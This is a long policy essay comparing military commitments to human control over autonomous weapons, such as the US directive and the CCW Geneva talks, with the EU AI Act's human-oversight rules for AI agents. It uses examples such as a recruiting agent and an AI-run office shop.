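# What Military Commitments to Human Responsibility Imply for Human Oversight of General-Purpose AI

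## What have armed forces promised, and what does AI law require?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Since 2012, armed forces and diplomats have tried to set down how much judgment people must keep over such weapons and who is responsible for the damage they do. Civilian law took up a similar question later. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies may sell certain AI systems only if people can oversee them. Around the same time, general-purpose AI models began to act on computers and networks with little human direction. Because the military debate has gone on longer and produced many more drafts, it is a natural source of lessons about human oversight of AI, though it is easy to draw the wrong ones.

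### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is defined by its function rather than its appearance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person activates the system, which then starts an attack by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target. The person who activated it may not know what it will hit, or when or where. Many military drones don't meet the definition because a remote pilot chooses the target and fires. A weapon can meet the definition without using artificial intelligence.

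Two weapons from the last century show the range of designs. The Phalanx is a gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the radar detects a fast object closing on the ship, the computer assesses the threat, and the gun fires, all within seconds. The Israeli Harpy is an offensive weapon. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there until it detects the right kind of radar signal, then dives on the source.

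Two terms usually describe a person's role in firing a weapon. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire a shot until that person approves it, and "on the loop" if the weapon fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A sailor supervising a Phalanx in automatic mode is on the loop. Once a Harpy has been launched, nobody needs to be in or on the loop.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on those who plan or carry out an attack. They must distinguish between civilians and combatants and aim only at combatants and military objects. They must hold back if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, which include checking the target and calling off the attack when the facts change. Proportionality is particularly hard for a machine to judge, because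 the value of a target depends on a commander's plans and can change within the hour. Anews reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make such complex assessments at all. Whatever machines can do, the legal duties stay with people, so a Harpy crew has to form its judgment before launch, for every radar the weapon might find and for as long as it might circle.

### The American directive

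The US Defense Department issued one of the first national policies on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on 25 January 2023 and is the version now in force. Both versions require designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

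That wording does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. There is still disagreement over whether the phrase's flexibility is a strength or an evasion.

Most of the phrase's meaning comes from the procedures around it. Under the directive, testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy trying to defeat it, and that it will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which the system will take, and they need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Two under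 secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. The weapon must go through the process again if a substantial change to its algorithms, missions or set of targets takes it outside what the officials approved.

Weapons like the Phalanx are exempt from the directive's senior review if an operator supervises them, they defend certain kinds of places, vehicles or vessels, and they fire at objects and not at people. This is evidently because an operator facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve targets one by one. The directive does not apply to autonomous "cyberspace capabilities" at all, so the best-known military policy on machine autonomy leaves out the domain where AI agents mostly work.

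It is also an internal order that binds the department but not other states. The department can rewrite it, and the 2023 text is now due for revision.

### From a slogan to a Geneva text

Campaigners wanted something firmer. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", and a new international coalition, Stop Killer Robots, adopted it. The phrase has no agreed legal definition, but the core demand is that people should have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva on 4 March, says that accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control, and that users' working understanding of the system is a key component of that control. The coalition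 wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

States have debated autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and any deal is likely to settle at the lowest common denominator, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, observes. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* follows the talks from a first mandate in 2013 to the guiding principles the parties endorsed in 2019. Those principles state that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States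 could accept this fairly easily, but the principles did not specify what a person must do to retain responsibility.

In 2023 the parties gave their group of governmental experts the more concrete task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This meant that diplomats would draft the contents of a possible treaty without agreeing that there should be one. They met formally for thirty days over three years, working from a "rolling text" that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept rewriting.

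The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), lays out the structure at length, but it is a draft, and the final version lost parts of it. The December draft had two tiers. It prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For all others it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the American phrase and the campaigners' one. The draft then listed ways for states to supply that control:

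- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention;
- a means of deactivating the weapon in time.

The same draft also covered testing, training, legal reviews and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it.

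The experts adopted their final report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, though the official date is Friday 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report still contains a description of the weapons, a requirement of human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. According to Human Rights Watch, it no longer contains references to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on the changes. The removal of design and development probably matters most for a comparison with AI law, since the AI Act works largely by imposing duties on those who design systems.

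The December draft had a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. On 3 September, in the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said he was removing a paragraph on these matters because he had found no acceptable verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He suggested that the paragraph might return in later negotiations.

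The definition survived, with a clarification that also matters outside the military. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record a few hours before adoption that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He added that a human has made the selection if personnel themselves pick out a group of targets, such as a particular formation, but that the system is still an autonomous weapon if they only name a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) similarly treats the capacity to select a target without a person as the core of the definition.

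The text the states agreed on is not a settled doctrine of human control. Türkiye joined the consensus with a statement that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the result fell well below its expectations. All three still accepted the text, which is worth having as a list of points that nobody would veto.

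The parties' review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 was supposed to decide what to do with the elements. By September, 76 states, 70 of them with a vote in the CCW, wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. States instead settled on two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The expert group is to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted to reporters that the path to a binding treaty "is still open", and that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

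### General-purpose AI and the European rules

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The most capable of these models are called frontier AI. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a general-purpose model, that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction at each step. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to find and fix the fault that prevents some customers from paying. The agent reads the error logs, searches the code, writes a correction and tests it. If it has permission, it also puts the new version on the live site. It may take hundreds of small actions that the shop's staff did not individually choose.

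A general-purpose model is like the Harpy in that a person sets the goal and the system fills in the details. But the Harpy looks for one kind of signal and does one thing when it finds it. The Pentagon's principles, which the 2023 directive repeats, call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses", and a general-purpose model is designed to be almost the opposite.

EU law has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them, so both sets of rules apply. The rules for systems depend on their risk. The Act bans some practices outright, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as a safety component in a medical device, must meet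 requirements that include human oversight under Article 14. Systems that talk to people or generate content have transparency duties, and most others have few or no specific duties.

A person's or company's duties depend on their role. A provider develops a system and places it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a software firm builds a recruiting tool on another company's model and sells it to a bank, the firm is the provider of the system, the bank is the deployer, and the company behind the model has separate duties as a provider of general-purpose AI. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in classifying it this way.

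Whether Article 14 applies therefore does not depend on how autonomous a system is. The agent that repairs the payment page acts with great freedom but is probably not classed as high-risk, though it would be if it sorted job applications. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act where their use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American policy excludes cyberspace capabilities, so neither text covers an agent that attacks computer networks for an army. The civilian rules that matter most here, the Act's high-risk duties, are binding but do not yet apply, and they include the article on human oversight. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety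 laws. In Geneva, more than a decade of argument has produced no binding rules.

Both sets of rules face the same practical problems. Oversight can be nominal, with a person formally in charge who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. This is more likely when systems act quickly, because a missile defence system or a software agent can finish acting before anyone understands what it is doing. Even the developers of modern AI often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. When harm occurs, responsibility is divided among the people who designed, approved or used the system, and each group can plausibly blame the others.

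## How does meaningful human control compare with the EU AI Act's oversight article?

Meaningful human control began as a demand about weapons, and analysts and philosophers later broke it down into criteria. Article 14 of the AI Act is product law that places duties on companies that sell certain systems. The two overlap a good deal on what the person in charge must know and be able to do. They differ more on who is held accountable afterwards and on which systems they cover.

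### The criteria for meaningful human control

Article 36, the British organisation behind the phrase, set out its key elements in a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and the place where they will use it. A person must judge and act in time, and be able to intervene in time. There must also be accountability to a certain standard. A Harpy crew with a perfectly reliable weapon could still fail this test if their map of the area was a week old.

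The American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed a shorter list in 2015, after looking at how armed forces already control their weapons. It has three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure the attack is lawful;
- designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained, so that people control its use effectively.

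This list does not include intervention after launch. A gunner cannot call back a shell, but few people would say that this puts artillery outside human control.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked in 2018 when it is fair to hold a person responsible for what an autonomous system does. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces their answer to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control". In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and they have made that mechanism their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing.

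Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as tracking a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. Suppose a Harpy's crew wants to destroy an air-defence radar and to spare civilians. The Harpy tracks the military aim, because it doesn't attack without a radar signal. It doesn't track the concern for civilians, because it would still attack if a family moved into the house next to the radar. The crew can fix this by launching only over empty desert. They wouldn't have launched if people lived there, so the crew and weapon together track the concern for civilians.

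Some reasons for an action are more immediate than others. Baum and colleagues use the philosopher Giulio Mecacci's example of a car with a self-driving mode. The car may brake, merge and yield faultlessly and still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The reason to brake now is called "proximal", and the plan for the whole trip is called "distal". A system that acts for hours can respond correctly to every proximal reason and still do the wrong thing because it ignores a distal one.

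Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. An officer who knows which radars a Harpy reacts to and how long it circles, and who accepts responsibility for the attack, satisfies the condition. Suppose instead that a carmaker's engineers know that its automatic mode misjudges parked lorries, but consider every crash the driver's responsibility. The driver has agreed to take over in an emergency but doesn't know about the problem. Tracing fails, even with a driver at the wheel the whole time, because nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

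Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine or approve its actions one by one. That makes the philosophers' account easier to apply to software agents than the popular idea of a person with a finger on a button. The account is also vaguer because, as Baum and colleagues point out, it leaves open which reasons, and whose, a system ought to track. According to Liu and Xu, the United States criticises the whole concept of meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous. The criteria only partly address that complaint, since none of them specifies how predictable a weapon must be or how much information is enough.

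### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A dashboard that no one can understand would not meet this requirement.

Under Article 14(2), the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so it is partly a backstop.

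Article 14(3) makes the amount of oversight depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", it sets no fixed amount. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The maker of a recruiting tool might program it to hold every rejection for a day, or instruct customers to have a second recruiter check a sample.

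Article 14(4) is the most concrete part. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
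- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The provider must make these abilities possible, but Article 14(4) does not oblige the overseer to use any of them. Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This duty falls on the deployer because a provider can supply an override button but cannot ensure that an employee who presses it keeps her job. A company can be a deployer without running the software. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the Commission's November guidelines on transparency, under which a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, and this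 "does not necessarily require technical control". A firm that hires an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer.

Companies are waiting for a standard that sets out the engineering detail of human oversight. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard for oversight, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish the delayed standards in the last quarter of 2026 and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts straight after a positive enquiry vote. The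 paper also cites a report in which The Future Society, a policy institute, predicts that the standards will "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

Legislators postponed the duties partly because the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they nevertheless chose fixed dates, so Article 14 will apply to recruitment systems in December 2027 even if there is no standard to follow.

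### The two compared

| | Meaningful human control | Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Commanders and operators, with designers and testers in support | The provider, which makes oversight possible, and the deployer, which appoints the overseer |
| At what stage | From design to use, with most weight on the decision to use force | Design before sale, then oversight during use |
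| What the person must know | The weapon, the target, the surroundings and their own responsibility | The system's capacities and limits, the meaning of its output and the risk of automation bias |
| What the person must be able to do | Make an informed decision in time and, on Article 36's list, intervene in time | Decline to use the system, override or reverse its output, intervene and stop it |
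| Who answers afterwards | A person who understood the system and accepted responsibility | The provider or deployer, for breaches of its own duties |

The Act's clearest advantage is that it is legally binding. Companies that breach these duties will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The Act also divides oversight duties between seller and user, whereas the philosophers require only "at least one" suitable person somewhere in the chain. It names automation bias, which none of the three accounts lists as a criterion. It also requires the overseer to have authority, while a well-informed person with no authority to refuse would pass several of the tests for weapons.

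Meaningful human control requires two things that Article 14 does not. The first is a person who is answerable for the system's decisions. The Act's duties fall on the provider and the deployer, which are usually companies. A company can meet all of these duties while nobody in it regards the system's decisions as their own, and it can cause harm without breaching any of them. The second is the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the purposes of the people who use it. An overseer may have all five abilities listed in Article 14 over a system that ranks people on the wrong basis. The Act deals with biased data and poor accuracy in separate articles, but it has no equivalent of the tracking condition.

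Meaningful human control and Article 14 also call for different information. Horowitz and Scharre want operators to know about the target and its surroundings, as well as the weapon. Article 14(4) is mostly about understanding the AI system, perhaps because a provider cannot supply facts about cases it will never see. The deployer has to supply those facts, and the Act comes closest to requiring this with the word "competence" in Article 26(2).

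### Which agents Article 14 covers

Article 14 covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models as such. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent and the model behind it are regulated separately, and Article 14 can apply only to the agent.

Model companies do have a different kind of oversight duty. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commits providers of the riskiest models to allocate four responsibilities among their own people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. "Oversight" here means supervising how the company manages its risks, and it does not require anyone to be able to stop a particular agent in a customer's office.

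An agent can fall outside Article 14 too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. With improved models and oversight tools, it did much better at Anthropic, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. Running a shop isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a company could sell such an agent without complying with Article 14.

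The list in Annex III names specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing. Safety components and certain regulated products become high-risk by a separate route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply the list. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, judged from its instructions, technical documents and advertising.

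If a provider presents a general-purpose agent as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes them. An office assistant sold as able to "take any task off your team's hands" could therefore be high-risk, since one such task is sorting CVs. A business customer can also make an agent high-risk by changing its purpose to screening job applicants, and may then take on the provider's obligations.

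A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting an agent into harmless parts. The European Commission would assess linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it specifically mentions agentic systems. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, improve work that a person has finished, or detect patterns in past decisions. But it never exempts a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them, such as their reliability or performance at work.

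The AI Act draws this boundary in almost the opposite way from the Geneva definition, which considers capability rather than intention and excludes weapons whose targets are selected by a person. Under the Act, the provider's intention comes first, though the draft guidelines also consider capability for general-purpose systems. Human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the high-risk list. At most, it helps show that a system's task is narrow enough for an exemption, so a firm cannot add a reviewer to a high-risk system and declare it low-risk. This is probably the better rule for civilian AI, because a firm can easily add a reviewer on paper.

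The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026, and a final version is due by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft.

The Act's timing leaves another gap. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A recruiting agent launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, which may happen soon for this kind of product.

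### An agent that screens job applications

Suppose the recruiting tool that the bank in the previous section buys from the software firm is an agent. The bank advertises five posts for financial advisers and receives 600 applications. Overnight, the agent reads and scores them, books interviews with the best thirty candidates and writes to reject the rest.

This agent is high-risk. The European Commission gives several similar examples, including a ranking tool where recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement algorithmic recommendations". A separate product that only scheduled interviews or checked a licence against an official register would be exempt, but an agent that also scores people is not.

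Under Article 14, the software firm has to tell the bank what the agent does badly, for example that it undervalues foreign qualifications. Recruiters must be able to see what a score is based on and change it, and to stop the agent partway through the applications without losing track of who has received a letter. Oversight is weakest for the overnight rejections, because an employer can withdraw one only if somebody notices the mistake, and by then the candidate may have taken another job. A sensible design would hold the letters until a recruiter has reviewed them. Under Article 26(2), the bank must choose recruiters who know the work, train them on the agent and give them the authority to depart from its ranking. The "necessary support" that the article also requires should include enough time to read applications.

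The criteria for weapons raise different questions about the same night's work. Horowitz and Scharre would want a conscious, informed decision. A recruiter who approves 570 rejections with one click has decided on the batch, much as a Harpy crew decides on an area and not on each radar. That might be enough if she knows how the agent sorts people and roughly who has applied. Article 36's elements would also require the agent to be predictable. If rewording a CV without changing any facts moves a candidate a hundred places, recruiters cannot predict what the agent will do.

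Tracking can be tested by editing the applications. Adding a required licence to an application should raise its score, and changing the name from a man's to a woman's should leave the score unchanged. An agent that learned from the bank's past hiring might fail the second test even if it followed the whole job description. An agent could also pass both tests and miss a distal reason, such as the bank's plan to recruit people from outside finance. The relevant reasons include those in equality law as well as the bank's own, since some banks might like to hire people who resemble their present staff.

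Tracing requires somebody who understands the agent and accepts responsibility for what it does. The model company's engineers know how they trained the model but don't know about the vacancies. The software firm's product manager knows where the scoring goes wrong. The bank's head of recruitment knows the job and the law, but knows the agent only from its manual. If the firm properly explains the agent's weaknesses to her and she accepts responsibility for the rejections, she meets the condition. The bank could comply with Article 26(2) without meeting it, by appointing five trained recruiters with full authority who all regard the rejections as the agent's rather than their own.

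The Act does more for the applicants. The bank must tell them that it uses a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The three accounts of meaningful human control contain nothing similar. They concern the people who use the weapon and leave the protection of the people it may harm to IHL.

### Does Article 14(4) presuppose legible and reversible behaviour?

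The five abilities suit a system that produces a result and waits for a person to act on it. A person can read a credit score, doubt it and set it aside. Agents act without waiting, and Baum and colleagues argue that this is more than a practical difficulty. In their main example, a research-group leader has an agent that sorts her messages, sends routine replies and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but if she looks only at patterns, she may not see the harm until it has happened.

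Each ability then fails in some cases. Output is hard to interpret when every message reads well and the harm comes from all of them together. Each discount in Claude's shop was easy to understand, but the loss appeared only over weeks. An overseer cannot reverse the output once the agent has sent a journalist an unpublished result. Stopping doesn't always leave things in a safe state, because an agent halted halfway through updating a customer database may leave it worse than before. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

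The best reply is that Article 14 requires the provider to make an agent's behaviour legible and reversible enough, rather than presupposing that it already is. If a recruiter can't follow what an agent did, the provider has to redesign it, perhaps by having it present a plan first or by holding back steps it can't undo. Article 14(3) allows for measures built in before use, so oversight need not consist of watching the agent work. Baum and colleagues themselves propose that people set rules, limits and conditions for handing decisions back before the agent starts, and then inspect its work. They consider this arguably in line with Article 14. Nannini and colleagues conclude more strictly that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. On their reading, a provider could not sell such an agent for use in hiring.

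For job applications the reply seems right. Holding rejections for a day would barely affect the bank, and a firm has little excuse for not building in the delay. The reply is less convincing where delay would destroy most of an agent's value. A provider will then point to the phrases "technically feasible" and "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14, and argue that it has provided as much oversight as the product allows. The main open question is whether regulators should accept that argument, and no court can test it until the Article 14 duties apply.

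## Should the law ask for human judgment or for human approval?

Article 14 of the AI Act and the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" both leave open how much oversight is required. A legislator who wants a clearer rule can name a specific action and require a person to approve it every time. Armed forces and civilian lawmakers have tried both approaches, and which one works better seems to depend mostly on the action.

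### Rules and standards

Lawyers call an open requirement, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a standard, and a fixed one, such as "do not exceed 50 km/h", a rule. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*, that the two differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. The legislator decides what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a standard leaves drivers to guess what speed is reasonable until a court decides after an accident.

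The timing determines who has to work out what the law requires. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because the legislator has to study the subject first, but it is easier to follow. Everyone who applies a standard has to work out what it means, often with a lawyer's help. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to suit conduct that comes up often, since the legislator does the work once for thousands of cases, while standards tend to suit conduct that is rare and varied. A standard becomes more like a rule as courts decide cases under it and people learn the results.

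Rules are easier to predict than standards but are sometimes wrong for the case at hand, as when a 50 km/h limit allows drivers to go too fast on ice. People evade a rule by staying just outside its wording. For example, an employee who needs approval for payments over €1,000 might make two payments of €990. People evade a standard by judging their own conduct generously, and extensive written reasons can make almost any decision look appropriate.

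A requirement of human approval doesn't quite fit this account. Like other rules, it is easy to follow in the sense that everyone knows what to do, but somebody has to spend time on each approval. If a situation arises often, that is therefore a reason against an approval rule, even though it would be a reason for an ordinary rule such as a speed limit.

### Why the Pentagon chose "appropriate"

The United States explained the directive's wording to other governments in Geneva in a working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). The paper calls this wording "a deliberate decision" to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". One of its examples is an aircraft system that takes over to prevent an imminent crash into the ground and then returns control to the pilot. The system would be useless if it had to wait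 for the pilot's approval.

In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the paper says there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ by weapon, by kind of warfare, and even by function within the same weapon. Autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they could work where the enemy jams communications. An approval rule would remove this advantage, because an operator cannot approve the actions of a weapon that is out of contact. A separate American paper from 2018 argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians, but this is a claim about what such functions can do and needs testing for each weapon.

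The Pentagon still uses approval rules, but it applies them to types of weapon instead of individual shots. The senior officials who review autonomous weapons make a defined decision, and they make it rarely and with time to think. The deputy secretary of defense can waive their review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the department must notify Congress of any waiver.

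### What the phrase permits

Critics largely agree with the US government about what the phrase allows, and they object to it for that reason. Human Rights Watch (2020) told the Geneva talks that "control" is a stronger and broader term than "judgment", and that at least three-quarters of states had focused on control. *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 10*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, noted that the American delegation preferred to talk about judgment and about machines that help carry out commanders' intentions.

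Whether the law says "judgment" or "approval" matters because judgment can end before the attack begins. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". One decision could therefore cover a patrol lasting an hour or much longer. The commander also chooses the time and area limits that the directive requires.

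Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. When Bloomberg reported on a new US targeting doctrine in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor it, a Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official may have been describing current practice, but the directive does not require a human in the loop, so it would allow that practice to change.

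On Kaplow's account, a standard gets its content when courts or officials apply it and others learn what they decided. This rarely happens with weapons. American courts almost never review decisions about them, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through the directive's review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. Outsiders therefore have no body of decisions from which to learn what "appropriate" means, although there are good reasons for secrecy about weapons, and Congress is supposed to receive a yearly report on approvals until 2029.

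There is some evidence of how well the department follows flexible guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo rather than the weapons directive. Understaffing is probably part of the explanation, since the division that teaches people about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

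The directive's approval rules have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how a weapon is classified. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, although the Department of Defense requires officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argues that the definitions need an update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would extend them to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. At present, a program that picks a hundred targets and passes them to an officer might escape the directive on the grounds that the program itself is not a weapon system.

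### The bright line for nuclear weapons

US policy is much firmer on nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalties. The Lima statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

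A nuclear launch is close to the ideal case for an approval rule. It is easy to define and impossible to undo, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the rule doesn't slow daily work. The one difficulty is that a president who hears of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide. A human decision is still worth the delay, since a mistaken launch could be far worse than a late one.

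The rule covers only the act it names. An AI system could still analyse the radar data or draft the options, and a president who believed a false warning could order a launch without breaking the rule. The 2022 US nuclear posture review was broader because it promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

### The revision ordered in 2026

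The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump issued on 5 June 2026, requires an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. The new version is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

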